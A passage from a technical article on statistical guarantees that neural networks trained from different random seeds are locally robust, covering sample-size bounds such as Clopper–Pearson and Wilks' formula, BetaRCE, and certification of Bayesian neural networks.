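A case with one training example is small enough to calculate by hand. Take a network with one hidden ReLU layer and no constants, scaled so that $K(x,x)=1$ for inputs of length 1. Let the training input $x_1$ have label 1, and let the angle between $x$ and $x_1$ have a cosine of 0.8. The standard formulas for this network give $K(x,x_1)=0.827$, $\Theta(x,x_1)=1.463$ and $\Theta(x_1,x_1)=2$. Then $a(x)=1.463/2=0.732$, and

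$$\mu(x)=0.732,\qquad C(x,x)=1-2(0.732)(0.827)+0.732^2\approx 0.325 .$$

The standard deviation is 0.57, so the sign is correct for $\Phi(0.732/0.57)\approx 90\%$ of seeds.

### From one input to a whole ball

This 90% is a pointwise probability, which can be far higher than the probability that a network is right throughout the ball. An invented example with 784 input numbers shows how large the gap can be for a Gaussian random function. Suppose that the output near $x^*$ is

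$$f(x)=1+0.2z+G\cdot(x-x^*),$$

where $z$ is a standard normal number and $G$ is a list of 784 independent normal numbers with standard deviation 0.5. Consider a Euclidean ball of radius 0.1. At any fixed input in the ball, the standard deviation is at most 0.21, so the sign is right for more than 99.9999% of seeds.

The worst input lies in the direction opposite to $G$, where the small effects of all 784 numbers in $G$ add up. The length of $G$ is close to $0.5\sqrt{784}=14$, so moving 0.1 in that direction lowers the output by about 1.4. The minimum over the ball is then about $1+0.2z-1.4$, which is positive for only about 2% of seeds.

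A valid bound must therefore account for the largest downward deviation in the ball. Let $\mu_{\min}$ be the smallest mean in the ball, $s$ the largest standard deviation and $W$ the expected value of $\max_x(\mu(x)-f(x))$. A standard result about Gaussian random functions, the Borell–TIS inequality, implies that if $W<\mu_{\min}$, then

$$\Pr\big[f(x)>0\text{ for every }x\text{ in the ball}\big]\ \ge\ 1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_{\min}-W)^2}{2s^2}\right).$$

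In the example, $W$ is about 1.4 and the mean is 1, so the inequality does not apply. At a radius of 0.03, $W$ falls to 0.42 and the bound is about 98%. Calculating $W$ requires the covariance between different inputs as well as the variance at each one. Two functions can have the same variance at every point but very different minima if one moves up and down as a whole and the other varies sharply within the ball.

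### How far real networks are from the limit

Lee and colleagues prove that the gap between a network and its linear approximation shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width, so quadrupling the width halves the bound on the gap. The proof assumes squared loss and a sufficiently small learning rate. In their experiments, the calculated mean and variance closely matched those of the outputs of 100 very wide networks trained from different random initial weights.

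Ordinary training often breaks these assumptions. In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020), Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues found that large learning rates and penalties on large weights make finite networks behave differently from their infinite-width limits. The limiting kernels were more accurate than finite fully connected networks but less accurate than finite convolutional ones. *Deep Learning versus Kernel Learning* (Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) reports that the tangent kernel of practical networks changes rapidly during the first few epochs, whereas it stays constant in the infinite-width limit.

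The formula would not describe Le and Cao's small ResNets exactly either. It has a version for stopping at a fixed time, but not for stopping at an accuracy threshold, as they do, which makes the stopping time depend on the seed. It also covers only the random initial weights, not the order of the data or the random rotations of the images.

In the limit, every seed would give the same function if developers subtracted the initial network's output $f_0$ from the score throughout training and use, because the bracket in the formula would vanish. Developers could test this prediction on their own networks. A narrow network would still vary between seeds, because its tangent kernel also depends on the random initial weights, and the remaining spread would show how much of the variation the limit does not describe.

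## How many networks must be trained and checked to say something about the next one?

If 59 networks trained from independent seeds all have a required property, a developer can claim with 95% confidence that the next one will have it with probability at least 95%. If only ten networks are checked and all have the property, the developer can claim a probability of at least 74% with the same confidence. The calculation requires no model of how weights or outputs vary between seeds, because it uses only the number of successes in a random sample of trained networks.

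### When every network passes

Suppose the pipeline, the verifier, an input $x^*$ and a radius are fixed. A network passes if the verifier proves that the network is locally robust at $x^*$. Let $p$ be the unknown probability that a network trained from a random seed passes. If a developer trains $n$ networks from independently drawn seeds, all of them pass with probability $p^n$.

For $n=10$, this probability is less than 5% whenever $p$ is below 0.74. A developer who claims that $p$ is at least 0.74 whenever ten out of ten networks pass will therefore make a false claim in at most 5% of such experiments. For any $n$, the same argument gives

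$$p\ \ge\ 0.05^{1/n}\qquad\text{with 95\% confidence.}$$

The 95% is how often the procedure avoids a false claim. It isn't the probability that $p$ exceeds 0.74, since $p$ is a fixed property of the pipeline.

To reach a target $t$, the developer needs $n\ge \ln 0.05/\ln t$ networks, which is 59 for $t=0.95$ and 299 for $t=0.99$. For targets near 1, this is about $3/(1-t)$, so cutting the allowed failure probability tenfold takes ten times as many networks. The team that retrained every week and wanted a 95% chance of a year without failures needed a failure probability of 0.1%. Demonstrating that by sampling would take about 3,000 networks.

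Verification requires computing time beyond that needed for training. At the five-minute limit that Le and Cao used, checking 59 networks on 100 inputs for a single radius could take 20 days on one machine.

It takes far fewer networks to find the mode prediction, the label that networks from a pipeline most often give an input. Black and colleagues train $n$ networks from independent random states and apply a binomial test to the votes for the two leading labels. If two labels were equally common, ten networks would all agree with a probability of only 0.2%, so ten matching votes are enough to identify the most common label. However, the share of networks that give that label could still be 74% or 99.9%.

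### When some networks fail

Suppose that $k$ of the $n$ networks pass. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound $p_L$ is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or more passes would have a probability of exactly 5%:

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\,p_L^{\,j}(1-p_L)^{n-j}=0.05 .$$

When $k=n$, only the term $p_L^{\,n}$ remains, which gives the earlier formula. With ten networks, one failure lowers the bound from 0.74 to 0.61, and two failures lower it to 0.49.

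A plan that tolerates no failures is the cheapest, but it often rejects good pipelines. If the true $p$ is 0.99, all 59 networks pass with a probability of only 55%. Larger samples that tolerate a failure or two are more likely to succeed:

| Failures | Networks needed for $p\ge0.90$ | For $p\ge0.95$ | For $p\ge0.99$ | Chance of showing $p\ge0.95$ if $p=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 | 55% |
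| At most 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 | 76% |
| At most 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 | 87% |

The developer has to fix the sample size before seeing the results. Suppose a developer checks 59 networks, finds one failure and trains 34 more in the hope of meeting the requirement for 93, which allows one failure. If $p$ is exactly 0.95, the probability of passing either with no failures in the first 59 or with one failure in all 93 is about 7.5%, which exceeds the permitted 5%.

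The usual textbook interval, the observed share plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, is unsuitable here. For ten passes out of ten, it gives 100% plus or minus zero. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows that even large samples do not reliably make the interval accurate. For an event with a probability of 0.005, the nominal 95% interval from 592 trials contains the true value only 79% of the time. Guarantees over seeds usually concern failure probabilities of about this size.

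### BetaRCE

Stępka and colleagues developed BetaRCE, a sampling method for counterfactual explanations. They first define a space of admissible models, which is the probability distribution of all models that could result from complete retraining under a chosen set of changes. If only the seed can change, this is the distribution of networks that the pipeline produces.

Let $M$ be the original model and $M'$ a random one from this space. An explanation $x$ is $\delta$-robust if

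$$\Pr\big[M'(x)=M(x)\big]\ge\delta .$$

Here $\delta$ is the required probability of success, whereas in the earlier claims about seeds it was the permitted probability of failure.

Since this probability is unknown, Stępka and colleagues describe it with a Beta distribution, a family of bell-shaped, skewed or U-shaped curves between 0 and 1. Before seeing any retrained model, they use the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), which puts extra weight near 0 and 1. The method then has three steps:

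1. Train $k$ models from the admissible space.
2. Add 1 to the first parameter for each model that gives $x$ the desired label, and 1 to the second for each model that does not. After $z$ successes the distribution is $\text{Beta}(z+\tfrac12,\ k-z+\tfrac12)$.
3. Accept $x$ if this distribution puts a probability of at least $\alpha$ on values above $\delta$. Stępka and colleagues call such a point $(\delta,\alpha)$-robust.

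If an explanation fails, BetaRCE looks for a nearby one that passes. It samples candidates in a sphere around the explanation and halves the radius until no candidate inside passes. It then searches outwards in growing shells and returns the closest candidate that passes. It tests every candidate on the same $k$ models, so the developer trains them only once.

Stępka and colleagues used networks with three layers of 128 units, $k=32$ and $\alpha=0.95$. For each data set, they generated 90 explanations with a search method called Growing Spheres and tested each on 30 new networks. The results below are for new networks that differed from the original only in their seed.

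| Data set | Still valid before BetaRCE (%) | After, $\delta=0.8$ (%) | After, $\delta=0.9$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 85.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| HELOC | 75.2 | 82.6 | 90.2 |
| Wine | 87.7 | 91.4 | 95.4 |
| Breast Cancer | 88.6 | 92.0 | 94.5 |
| Car Evaluation | 76.6 | 93.9 | 97.2 |

Every average reached its target, with only a small increase in distance from the original input. On HELOC with $\delta=0.9$, the average distance, summed over all features, rose from 2.78 to 2.91.

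However, another experiment with $\delta=0.9$ gave an average of 89.0% over several data sets, with a standard error of 0.8 points. The shortfall from 90% could be chance, but 90% is a lower bound, so accepted points should average clearly above it. With 32 networks, $\delta=0.9$ requires all 32 to agree, which would rarely happen at a point where the true share was 89%.

The search over candidates is a likely reason. Suppose that BetaRCE tries 1,000 candidates, that 80% of networks accept each one, and that outcomes at different candidates are unrelated. The probability that all 32 networks accept a given candidate is 0.08%, but the probability that they all accept at least one of the 1,000 is about 55%. Real candidates lie close together and tend to get the same labels, so the true effect is probably smaller.

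The returned point still satisfies the formal definition, which depends only on the count, but the networks counted are no longer a fair sample for that point because the search used them to choose it. Testing the final point on a fresh set of networks would remove the problem. Scenario programs, which optimise against sampled constraints, can account for the search.

### Replacing one label with a proof over a ball

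BetaRCE checks the label at one point, so it can accept an input at which no network is locally robust. For example, given enough samples, it would accept $x^*$ for the ten networks whose margins had narrow dips, because all ten label $x^*$ as A.

This can be fixed by counting a network as a success only if a verifier proves local robustness over the whole ball. The same statistics apply, because each network still either succeeds or fails. But the check takes much longer, since it replaces one evaluation per network with a proof that may take minutes or never finish.

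The developer also has to decide which label counts. BetaRCE requires the label that the original model gave, whereas local robustness allows each network its own label. If the application needs a particular label $y$, a network should count as a success only if it is robust with label $y$.

### Why the Bayesian bound is higher

For ten successes out of ten and $\alpha=0.95$, the BetaRCE rule gives a lower bound of about 0.83, compared with 0.74 from Clopper–Pearson. The difference comes from the Jeffreys prior, which assigns a 14% probability, before any training, to more than 95% of networks succeeding.

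The higher bound is less reliable if the developer wants to limit false claims for every possible pipeline. If the true $p$ is 0.80, there is an 11% chance that all ten networks succeed and the developer wrongly claims that $p$ is at least 0.83. If the true $p$ is just below 0.83, the error rate is about 15%. The error rate of the Clopper–Pearson bound never exceeds 5%.

Brown and colleagues nevertheless recommend the Jeffreys interval or the similar Wilson interval for samples of up to 40. Their recommendation is for two-sided intervals, and they consider an interval's length as well as how often it contains the true value. They also note that the reliability of both intervals drops sharply when the true probability is very close to 0 or 1. Their advice is reasonable for estimating a typical success rate, but Clopper–Pearson is the better choice for a guarantee that must hold even in unfavourable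 cases.

Stępka and colleagues' planning table is more cautious than their stated rule. For 12 networks at $\alpha=0.95$, the table gives a maximum lower bound of 0.753, whereas the Jeffreys prior gives about 0.85 and Clopper–Pearson 0.78. The table's figure matches a uniform prior with an error probability of 2.5%. Users of BetaRCE should therefore calculate the bound directly and state the prior.

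### Many inputs

Suppose that ten networks all pass at each of 100 inputs. The bound of 0.74 holds with 95% confidence at any one input named in advance, but 100 separate claims have 100 chances to be wrong. The union bound deals with this by dividing the permitted 5% error among them, which leaves 0.05% for each input:

$$p_i\ \ge\ 0.0005^{1/10}\approx 0.47\quad\text{for all 100 inputs }i\text{ at once.}$$

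This is valid even though the same ten networks are used for every input. Raising all 100 bounds to 0.95 takes 149 networks without a failure, compared with 59 for a single input. The required number of networks grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of inputs.

Even so, separate bounds allow for every network failing at some input, so it is better to define one event for the whole test set. A network passes only if the verifier proves it robust at all 100 inputs. If ten networks pass, then with 95% confidence the next one is robust at all 100 inputs with probability at least 0.74. The same lower bound then holds at each input separately, so in this case the union bound made the per-input bounds looser than necessary.

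Judging by Le and Cao's MNIST results, few ordinarily trained networks would pass such a strict test. A more practical event is "the certified fraction is at least $a$", with $a$ fixed in advance. The claim covers only the listed inputs, and extending it to new ones would require a second sampling argument, over inputs.

### The worst of $n$ networks

A developer may not know in advance which threshold $a$ is realistic. The worst result in the sample can serve as the threshold instead. Let $C_1,\dots,C_n$ be the certified fractions of the $n$ networks and $C_{n+1}$ that of the next one. All $n+1$ networks come from independent seeds, so each is equally likely to have the lowest value, and at most one can be strictly lower than all the others. Therefore

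$$\Pr\big[C_{n+1}<\min(C_1,\dots,C_n)\big]\ \le\ \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

For ten networks this is 1/11 (about 9%). If the worst of the ten had a certified fraction of 62%, the developer could use 62% as the threshold for the next network. By the same argument, the next network falls below the second-worst value with probability at most $2/(n+1)$.

The 9% (1/11) is an average over all the samples the developer could have drawn. If the ten sampled networks happen to be unusually good, the threshold is too high and the next network is more likely to fall below it. The true risk exceeds 1/11 in up to 39% of samples.

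A bound that allows for unlucky samples is weaker. If a share $t$ of all networks exceed some threshold, the worst of $n$ sampled networks exceeds it only if all $n$ do, which has probability $t^n$. So with 95% confidence, at least a share $0.05^{1/n}$ of future networks will match or exceed the worst of the $n$. For ten networks this share is again 74%, which leaves a risk of up to 26% that the next network does worse than all ten.

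Nuclear engineers know this result as Wilks' formula. According to *Wilks’ formula applied to computational tools* (2019), analysts like it because it is simple and fits established regulation. They run a simulation 59 times with randomly varied inputs and use the most extreme output as a limit that should cover 95% of cases.

The limit is often more cautious than necessary. In *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, Hallee and Metzroth (2017) tested the formula on a distribution whose 95th percentile was 1.645 and got an estimate of 2.313 from 59 runs. Similarly, the worst of 59 neural networks trained from different seeds will tend to fall well below the level that 95% of networks reach. Training 93 networks and using the second-worst result gives the same guarantee and usually a higher threshold.

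Pal and Makai (2004), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, object that repeating the search can easily give a more extreme limit. A second batch of 59 networks would have a lower worst result than the first about half the time. The threshold therefore depends partly on which seeds were drawn, though this does not contradict the 95% confidence.

They also note that the formula changes when there are limits on two or more quantities. For example, a developer might set a threshold at each of two radii, equal to the lowest certified fraction among the networks at that radius. The two thresholds can come from different networks, so the probability that the next network falls below at least one of them is up to $2/(n+1)$.

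### Choices that break the guarantee

The calculations assume that the checked networks are a random sample from the pipeline that will produce the next one. Le and Cao used the seeds 10, 20, ..., 100. A good random number generator should make these behave like random draws, but choosing the seeds at random removes any doubt. If every network is fine-tuned from one shared checkpoint, the claim covers only future networks fine-tuned from that checkpoint.

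**Discarding seeds.** Suppose a developer trains 20 networks and reports only ten that passed. If half of all networks pass, the developer has a 59% chance of finding at least ten, and readers would wrongly conclude from "ten out of ten" that at least 74% pass. Discarding is harmless if it follows a rule that is part of the pipeline, such as restarting any run that fails to reach a certain accuracy, and the same rule is applied to the next network.

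**Choosing $\varepsilon$ or the inputs afterwards.** A developer who examines many radii and reports the most favorable combination of radius and success count no longer has 95% confidence, because every combination had its own chance of error. But a rule fixed in advance, such as "the largest radius at which all ten networks have a proof", is safe. This radius is the smallest of the ten networks' certified radii, so the bound for the worst of $n$ applies. Picking an input afterwards is riskier. Among 1,000 inputs at which half of all networks pass, we would expect all ten tested networks to pass at about one.

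**Changing the pipeline.** New data, another optimiser or a different stopping rule produces a different distribution of networks. Stępka and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds do not hold for changes outside the admissible space, and they measured the effect. They used BetaRCE with $\delta=0.9$ and networks that differed only in their seed to adjust explanations from the DiCE method. On new seeds, 91.8% of the checks succeeded, compared with 80.5% when they also resampled the training data. For explanations from Growing Spheres, the success rate fell less, from 89.0% to 86.6%.

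If the claim is about the certified fraction, the verifier, its time limit and the hardware must stay the same too.

### Timeouts, attacks and false proofs

A verifier may run out of time on a robust network. Counting that network as a failure can only lower the number of successes, so the lower bound on the probability of robustness remains valid. Leaving it out could make the bound too high. If the verifier proves 10 networks robust and times out on five, the correct count is 10 out of 15, which gives a bound of 0.42. Dropping the five would raise the bound to 0.74, although all five may be non-robust.

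Surviving an attack has the opposite problem, because networks that are not robust can survive too. For a verifier that never issues a false proof,

$$\Pr[\text{proof}]\ \le\ \Pr[\text{robust}]\ \le\ \Pr[\text{survives the attack}].$$

A lower bound on the left-hand probability is also a lower bound on the middle one, but a lower bound on the right-hand probability is not. In the ten networks with narrow dips, for example, the margin is flat around $x^*$, so an attack that starts there and follows the gradient never moves, and all the networks survive it. With 59 such networks, a developer could claim that at least 95% survive, while the share that is robust is zero. Attacks can still establish an upper bound on the middle probability, since every counterexample proves that a network is not robust.

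The first inequality fails if the verifier has errors. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests verifiers on networks with hidden counterexamples. On one network, a configuration of α,β-CROWN declared every instance with a hidden counterexample robust under each of five verifier seeds, so repeating the verification would not have exposed the error. If up to 1% of networks from a pipeline receive a false proof, the developer has to lower the bound by one percentage point, for example from 95% to 94%, no matter how many networks are trained.

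## Can the probability be calculated from a distribution over weights?

If we know the probability distribution of a network's weights, we can prove bounds on the probability that a network drawn from it is robust. Bayesian neural networks provide such a distribution. The bounds need no confidence level, but the distribution usually covers only weights near those of one trained network, whereas different seeds lead to networks whose weights are far apart.

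A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior, a distribution $p(\theta)$ over the weights before training. Bayes' rule combines it with the likelihood $p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)$, which measures how well the weights explain the training data $\mathcal D$:

$$p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)\ \propto\ p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta).$$

The result is the posterior, which nobody can calculate exactly for a network of useful size, so developers approximate it. Variational inference searches a simple family of distributions for the closest match, usually with an independent normal distribution for each weight. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) produces a list of sampled weight vectors. Let $q$ be the distribution from either method.

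### Robust networks and a robust average

Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, define probabilistic robustness as the probability that a network drawn from $q$ gives a safe output on the whole input set $B$:

$$P_{\text{safe}}=\Pr_{\theta\sim q}\big[f(x;\theta)\text{ is safe for every }x\in B\big].$$

For a classifier, "safe" means the network gives the required label. The formula has the same form as the earlier claim $\Pr_S[R(\theta_S)]\ge 1-\delta$, except that the weights come from $q$ instead of a training run with a random seed.

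To make a prediction, a Bayesian neural network normally averages the class probabilities of many sampled networks and picks the class with the highest average. Wicker and colleagues call the network decision-robust if this averaged prediction stays safe throughout $B$.

The average of several networks can be robust even when none of the individual networks is. The ten networks in the earlier example each fail in a different narrow dip, so $P_{\text{safe}}$ is zero, but their average probability for class A never falls below 68%. The average can also fail to be robust when most of the networks are. If 60% of networks give A a probability of 51% throughout the ball and the rest give it 1%, then $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 60%, but the average probability for A is 31%.

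The averaged prediction is one fixed function, so a proof of its robustness is useful to someone who deploys the average. The proof does not give the probability that a single network is robust.

### Adding up boxes of weights

Wicker and colleagues calculate a lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$ in four steps:

1. Draw a weight vector from $q$ and build a box around it, in which each weight may vary by a chosen number of standard deviations.
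2. Propagate the input set and the weight box through the network together. When a weight and its input both vary over intervals, their product is smallest and largest at one of the four combinations of endpoints.
3. Keep the box if the whole output range is safe. Every network in the box is then safe on all of $B$.
4. Repeat, and add up the probabilities of the boxes.

The boxes must not overlap, or the sum would count some networks twice. (A correction using Bonferroni inequalities handles overlaps.) For independent bell curves with means $\mu_j$ and standard deviations $\sigma_j$, a box from $l_j$ to $u_j$ in each weight has probability

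$$\prod_j\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{u_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{l_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)\right].$$

For each box, an attack looks for an input in $B$, and interval propagation then checks whether every network in the box fails at that input. If they all fail, the box is unsafe. Subtracting the total probability of the unsafe boxes from 1 gives an upper bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$.

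The probability can be calculated exactly for a network with one weight. Let the output be $w\cdot x$, where $w$ is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The network is safe if its output is above 0.4 for every $x$ from 0.8 to 1.2. For a positive weight, the output is lowest at $x=0.8$, so the network is safe exactly when $w>0.5$. This has probability $\Phi(1)\approx 0.841$.

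Now take the box from 0.5 to 2.0. The four corner products are 0.4, 0.6, 1.6 and 2.4, so the output is above 0.4 everywhere except at the corner itself, where $w$ is exactly 0.5. That single value has probability zero. The box therefore proves

$$P_{\text{safe}}\ \ge\ \Phi(2)-\Phi(-1)\approx 0.819 .$$

The missing 0.022 is the probability of weights above 2, which are also safe. Adding a second box from 2 to 3 recovers nearly all of it. The upper bound uses the box from 0 to 0.5, which is unsafe because every weight in it gives an output of at most 0.4 at $x=0.8$. This box has probability 0.136, so $P_{\text{safe}}\le 1-0.136=0.864$.

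The same boxes are used to bound decision robustness. The program multiplies each box's probability by the lowest probability of the right class inside it, then adds the results, counting everything outside the boxes as zero. If the boxes contain 90% of the probability and the right class gets at least 70% throughout them, its average probability is at least 63%.

With HMC, $q$ is a finite list of weight vectors, so each box shrinks to a single network and the method verifies each network on the list. The resulting bound holds for the list. A claim about the posterior the list was sampled from would again need a confidence level, as in any sampling argument.

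### Reported results

In their largest experiment, Wicker and colleagues studied an aircraft collision-avoidance system made up of 40 small Bayesian networks that advise a pilot how to turn. They divided the input space into 1.8 million boxes and bounded $P_{\text{safe}}$ on each. They report a probability above 98% for 74% of the boxes and below 5% for about 21%, with about 6% undecided. These shares are approximate because the counts add up to about 11,000 more than the stated total. For the "strong left" and "strong right" advisories, the certified share was only 53% and 55%. Wicker and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few examples of these two advisories.

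The system's accuracy was 92%, and Wicker and colleagues conclude that roughly 18% of its decisions were correct but not robust. That figure appears to include the undecided boxes, some of which may be robust.

In their image experiments, they bound the averaged prediction. For an MNIST network with 128 hidden units, the average lower bound for the correct class stayed above 50% up to $\varepsilon=0.075$. For a convolutional network that distinguishes two German traffic signs, they certified 53.8% of 250 images at $\varepsilon=2/255$. Its accuracy was only 72% because they had trained it for robustness. Without robust training, the accuracy was 98%, but they could not certify any of the images they tested.

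The reported bounds for variational posteriors are hard to reconcile with the stated settings. In the collision-avoidance experiment, Wicker and colleagues used five weight boxes that extended 2.5 standard deviations to each side. Such a box contains at most 98.76% of the probability for each weight. With 1,000 independent weights, all five boxes together would contain at most 0.002% of the probability, and these networks have about 5,000 parameters according to the paper. A lower bound above 98% is therefore impossible. The MNIST network has about 100,000 weights, so five boxes of the same width would cover practically none of its distribution. Either the description leaves something out or the published bounds are too high.

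Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, found that the code published with the 2020 version of the method overestimated $P_{\text{safe}}$. For each weight, the code merged the intervals from all the safe boxes before multiplying the probabilities across weights, so it counted combinations of weights that no box contains. For example, suppose two weights are each uniform between 0 and 2, and the safe boxes are the square from 0 to 1 in both weights and the square from 1 to 2 in both. The boxes cover half of the distribution, but the code would return 100%. Batten and colleagues do not say whether the 2023 results contain the same error.

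### Why the bounds loosen as weights are added

The probability of a box is a product with one factor per weight, so it shrinks exponentially as the network grows. The following shares are for a single box centred on the mean of $q$, the position that contains the most probability:

| Reach of the box on each side | 1,000 weights | 100,000 weights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 6.7% | about $10^{-115}$% |
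| 4 standard deviations | 93.9% | 0.18% |
| 5 standard deviations | 99.94% | 94.4% |

Adding more boxes does not help much. Batten and colleagues point out that exponentially many boxes are needed if their width is fixed, whereas Wicker and colleagues estimate that the number must grow with the square of the number of hidden units. The table supports Batten and colleagues, since 100,000 weights would take more than $10^{116}$ boxes of three standard deviations.

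Widening the box solves this problem, since five standard deviations are enough even for 100,000 weights. But a wider box is harder to prove safe, because the proof must hold for the worst combination of weights. For example, suppose a hidden unit adds up 784 inputs, all equal to 1, with independent weights of standard deviation $\sigma$. The sum's standard deviation across sampled networks is only $28\sigma$, because most of the random changes cancel. In a box of five standard deviations, all 784 weights can move the same way, which shifts the sum by $3{,}920\sigma$. The proof must cover this shift, which is 140 times as large as the typical one, and each further layer can amplify it.

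Bound propagation also makes the bounds looser. Complete verifiers for ordinary networks treat the weights as constants, but in a Bayesian neural network, uncertain weights multiply hidden values that depend on other uncertain weights. Batten and colleagues note that exact methods based on mixed-integer linear programming cannot handle these products directly. Wicker and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may not converge to the true probability however many boxes they use.

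### Growing the boxes

Batten and colleagues replaced boxes of fixed width with boxes that grow. Their first algorithm, PIE, starts with a small box around a sampled weight vector and enlarges it in steps until the safety proof fails. Their second, GIE, also uses the gradient of the output with respect to each weight. It stretches the box further in directions that make the output safer or don't affect it, as when a weight feeds an inactive ReLU.

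They compared both algorithms with the older method after correcting its code, and allowed each method the same number of bound calculations per image. The percentages are lower bounds on $P_{\text{safe}}$, averaged over test images:

| Network | $\varepsilon$ | Fixed boxes (%) | PIE (%) | GIE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 layer of 128 | 0.025 | 26.0 | 56.9 | 58.4 |
| MNIST, 1 layer of 512 | 0.025 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 37.3 |
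| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 50 | 0.01 | 58.6 | 67.3 | 71.8 |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 150 | 0.001 | 49.8 | 54.9 | 56.4 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 35.6 |

Growing the boxes more than doubled some bounds but still did not give a useful bound for the largest MNIST network. The CIFAR-10 result is weaker than it looks because it covers only the unaltered image ($\varepsilon=0$) and treats only the last three layers as random.

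These distributions are also very narrow. The standard deviation of the weights was about $10^{-5}$ in the MNIST networks that Batten and colleagues took from earlier work, and about $10^{-3}$ in the networks with layers of 50 and 150 units, which they trained to have broader posteriors. With a spread of $10^{-5}$, the sampled networks are nearly identical, so at a given image either almost all of them are robust or almost none are. In one MNIST network, the bound was above 99.9% or below 0.1% for 89% of the correctly classified images. An average of 58% therefore means roughly that robustness was certified at 58% of the images, not that 58% of the networks are robust.

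Other recent work bounds different quantities. According to Batten and colleagues, BNN-DP (Adams and colleagues, 2023) uses dynamic programming to bound a Bayesian neural network's predictions over an input set. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) bounds generalisation under attack, but for linear models rather than neural networks.

### Sampling from the same distribution

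The sampling argument for seeds takes much less computation here, because drawing weights from a variational $q$ requires no further training. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) estimates probabilistic robustness from such samples, with a chosen limit on the chance of error. An ordinary verifier can check each sampled network because its weights are fixed, and the number of samples needed does not depend on the number of weights.

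Wicker and colleagues object that a bound with any chance of error may not be enough for safety-critical uses. But if 270 sampled networks all pass, a developer can claim that $P_{\text{safe}}$ is at least 95%, with at most a one-in-a-million chance of a false claim. For a large network, this is likely to be far more informative than a lower bound of zero that holds with certainty. The larger uncertainty is whether $q$ is the right distribution.

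### Does the posterior cover other seeds?

A bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$ applies directly to a system that draws its weights from $q$. For the bound to serve as a guarantee over seeds, $q$ would have to assign robust networks about the same probability as the training pipeline does.

Variational inference is itself a training run, with a starting point and a seed, so different runs can end with a different $q$. The initial $q$ can be concentrated near one set of weights. In the ImageNet benchmark in *probly* (2026), both the prior and the initial $q$ have their means at one set of pretrained weights, and the initial standard deviation is 0.001.

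*Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) compared networks trained from different seeds, whose predictions are averaged in a deep ensemble, with networks sampled around a single training run. The samples came from dropout, random directions and two kinds of Gaussian distribution fitted to the weights from the last part of training. The sampled networks made predictions similar to those of the original network. Equally accurate networks trained from other random initial weights disagreed with it on many more images, and this difference was larger for harder data sets and more powerful networks.

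The weight vectors of independent runs were also nearly at right angles. A different order of hidden units could explain the angles, but not the different predictions. The bell curves were stand-ins for variational posteriors, so the experiment is indirect evidence about variational inference. *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) reports a direct comparison on a small example, where restarting ordinary training several times approximated the posterior better than simple variational inference, because the restarts could reach separate regions.

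The bell curves may describe each region well. *Liberty or Depth* (2020) used HMC on small networks and found regions of the true posterior where the weights were nearly independent, especially in deeper networks. If this holds for larger networks, a variational $q$ is inaccurate mainly because it misses some regions.

The exact posterior is much broader. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran HMC on 512 specialised processors, using up to tens of thousands of passes through the training data per sample. For about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, a single long run captured nearly all of the variation found across several runs, although some weights still differed greatly between runs. A good set of posterior samples can therefore contain varied functions, but few developers have enough compute to produce one.

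### Are seed ensembles samples from the posterior?

Researchers disagree about how closely a deep ensemble resembles the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues found that ensemble predictions were closer to those of HMC than standard variational inference predictions were, and took this as support for viewing ensembles as a Bayesian approximation. But the ensemble and HMC predictions were still clearly distinct. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, concludes that ensembles lack the formal justification of traditional Bayesian methods. It also describes a modified ensemble that does approximate the posterior, in which a penalty pulls each network towards its own random draw from the prior.

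*Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022) treats an ordinary ensemble as variational inference with all the probability on a few points. Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, go further and argue that ensembles perform exact Bayesian averaging under a prior learned from the data. Variational inference with a learnable prior $\pi$ maximises

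$$\mathbb E_{\theta\sim q}\big[\log p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)\big]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi),$$

where the last term measures how far $q$ is from the prior. If the prior can take any form, setting $\pi=q$ makes this term zero. The remaining term is largest when $q$ puts all its probability on weights with the highest possible likelihood. An ensemble does this if every training run reaches such weights.

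The proof is valid under these assumptions, but it does not help with a guarantee over seeds. Every distribution over the best-fitting weights is optimal, including one that puts all its probability on a single network, so the theorem does not determine how often training reaches each network. Its assumption also fails for pipelines that stop early, such as Le and Cao's.

Even an exact posterior can give a different probability from the one training produces. In the earlier wide-network example with one training input, 90% of seeds gave the correct sign at $x$. Conditioning the same distribution of initial functions on the training label, as Bayes' rule does, gives the output at $x$ a mean of 0.827 and a standard deviation of 0.56, so the sign is correct with probability 93%. The gap is small here but may be larger in other networks.

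Close agreement between averaged predictions would not be enough either, because two distributions with similar averages can have very different values of $P_{\text{safe}}$.

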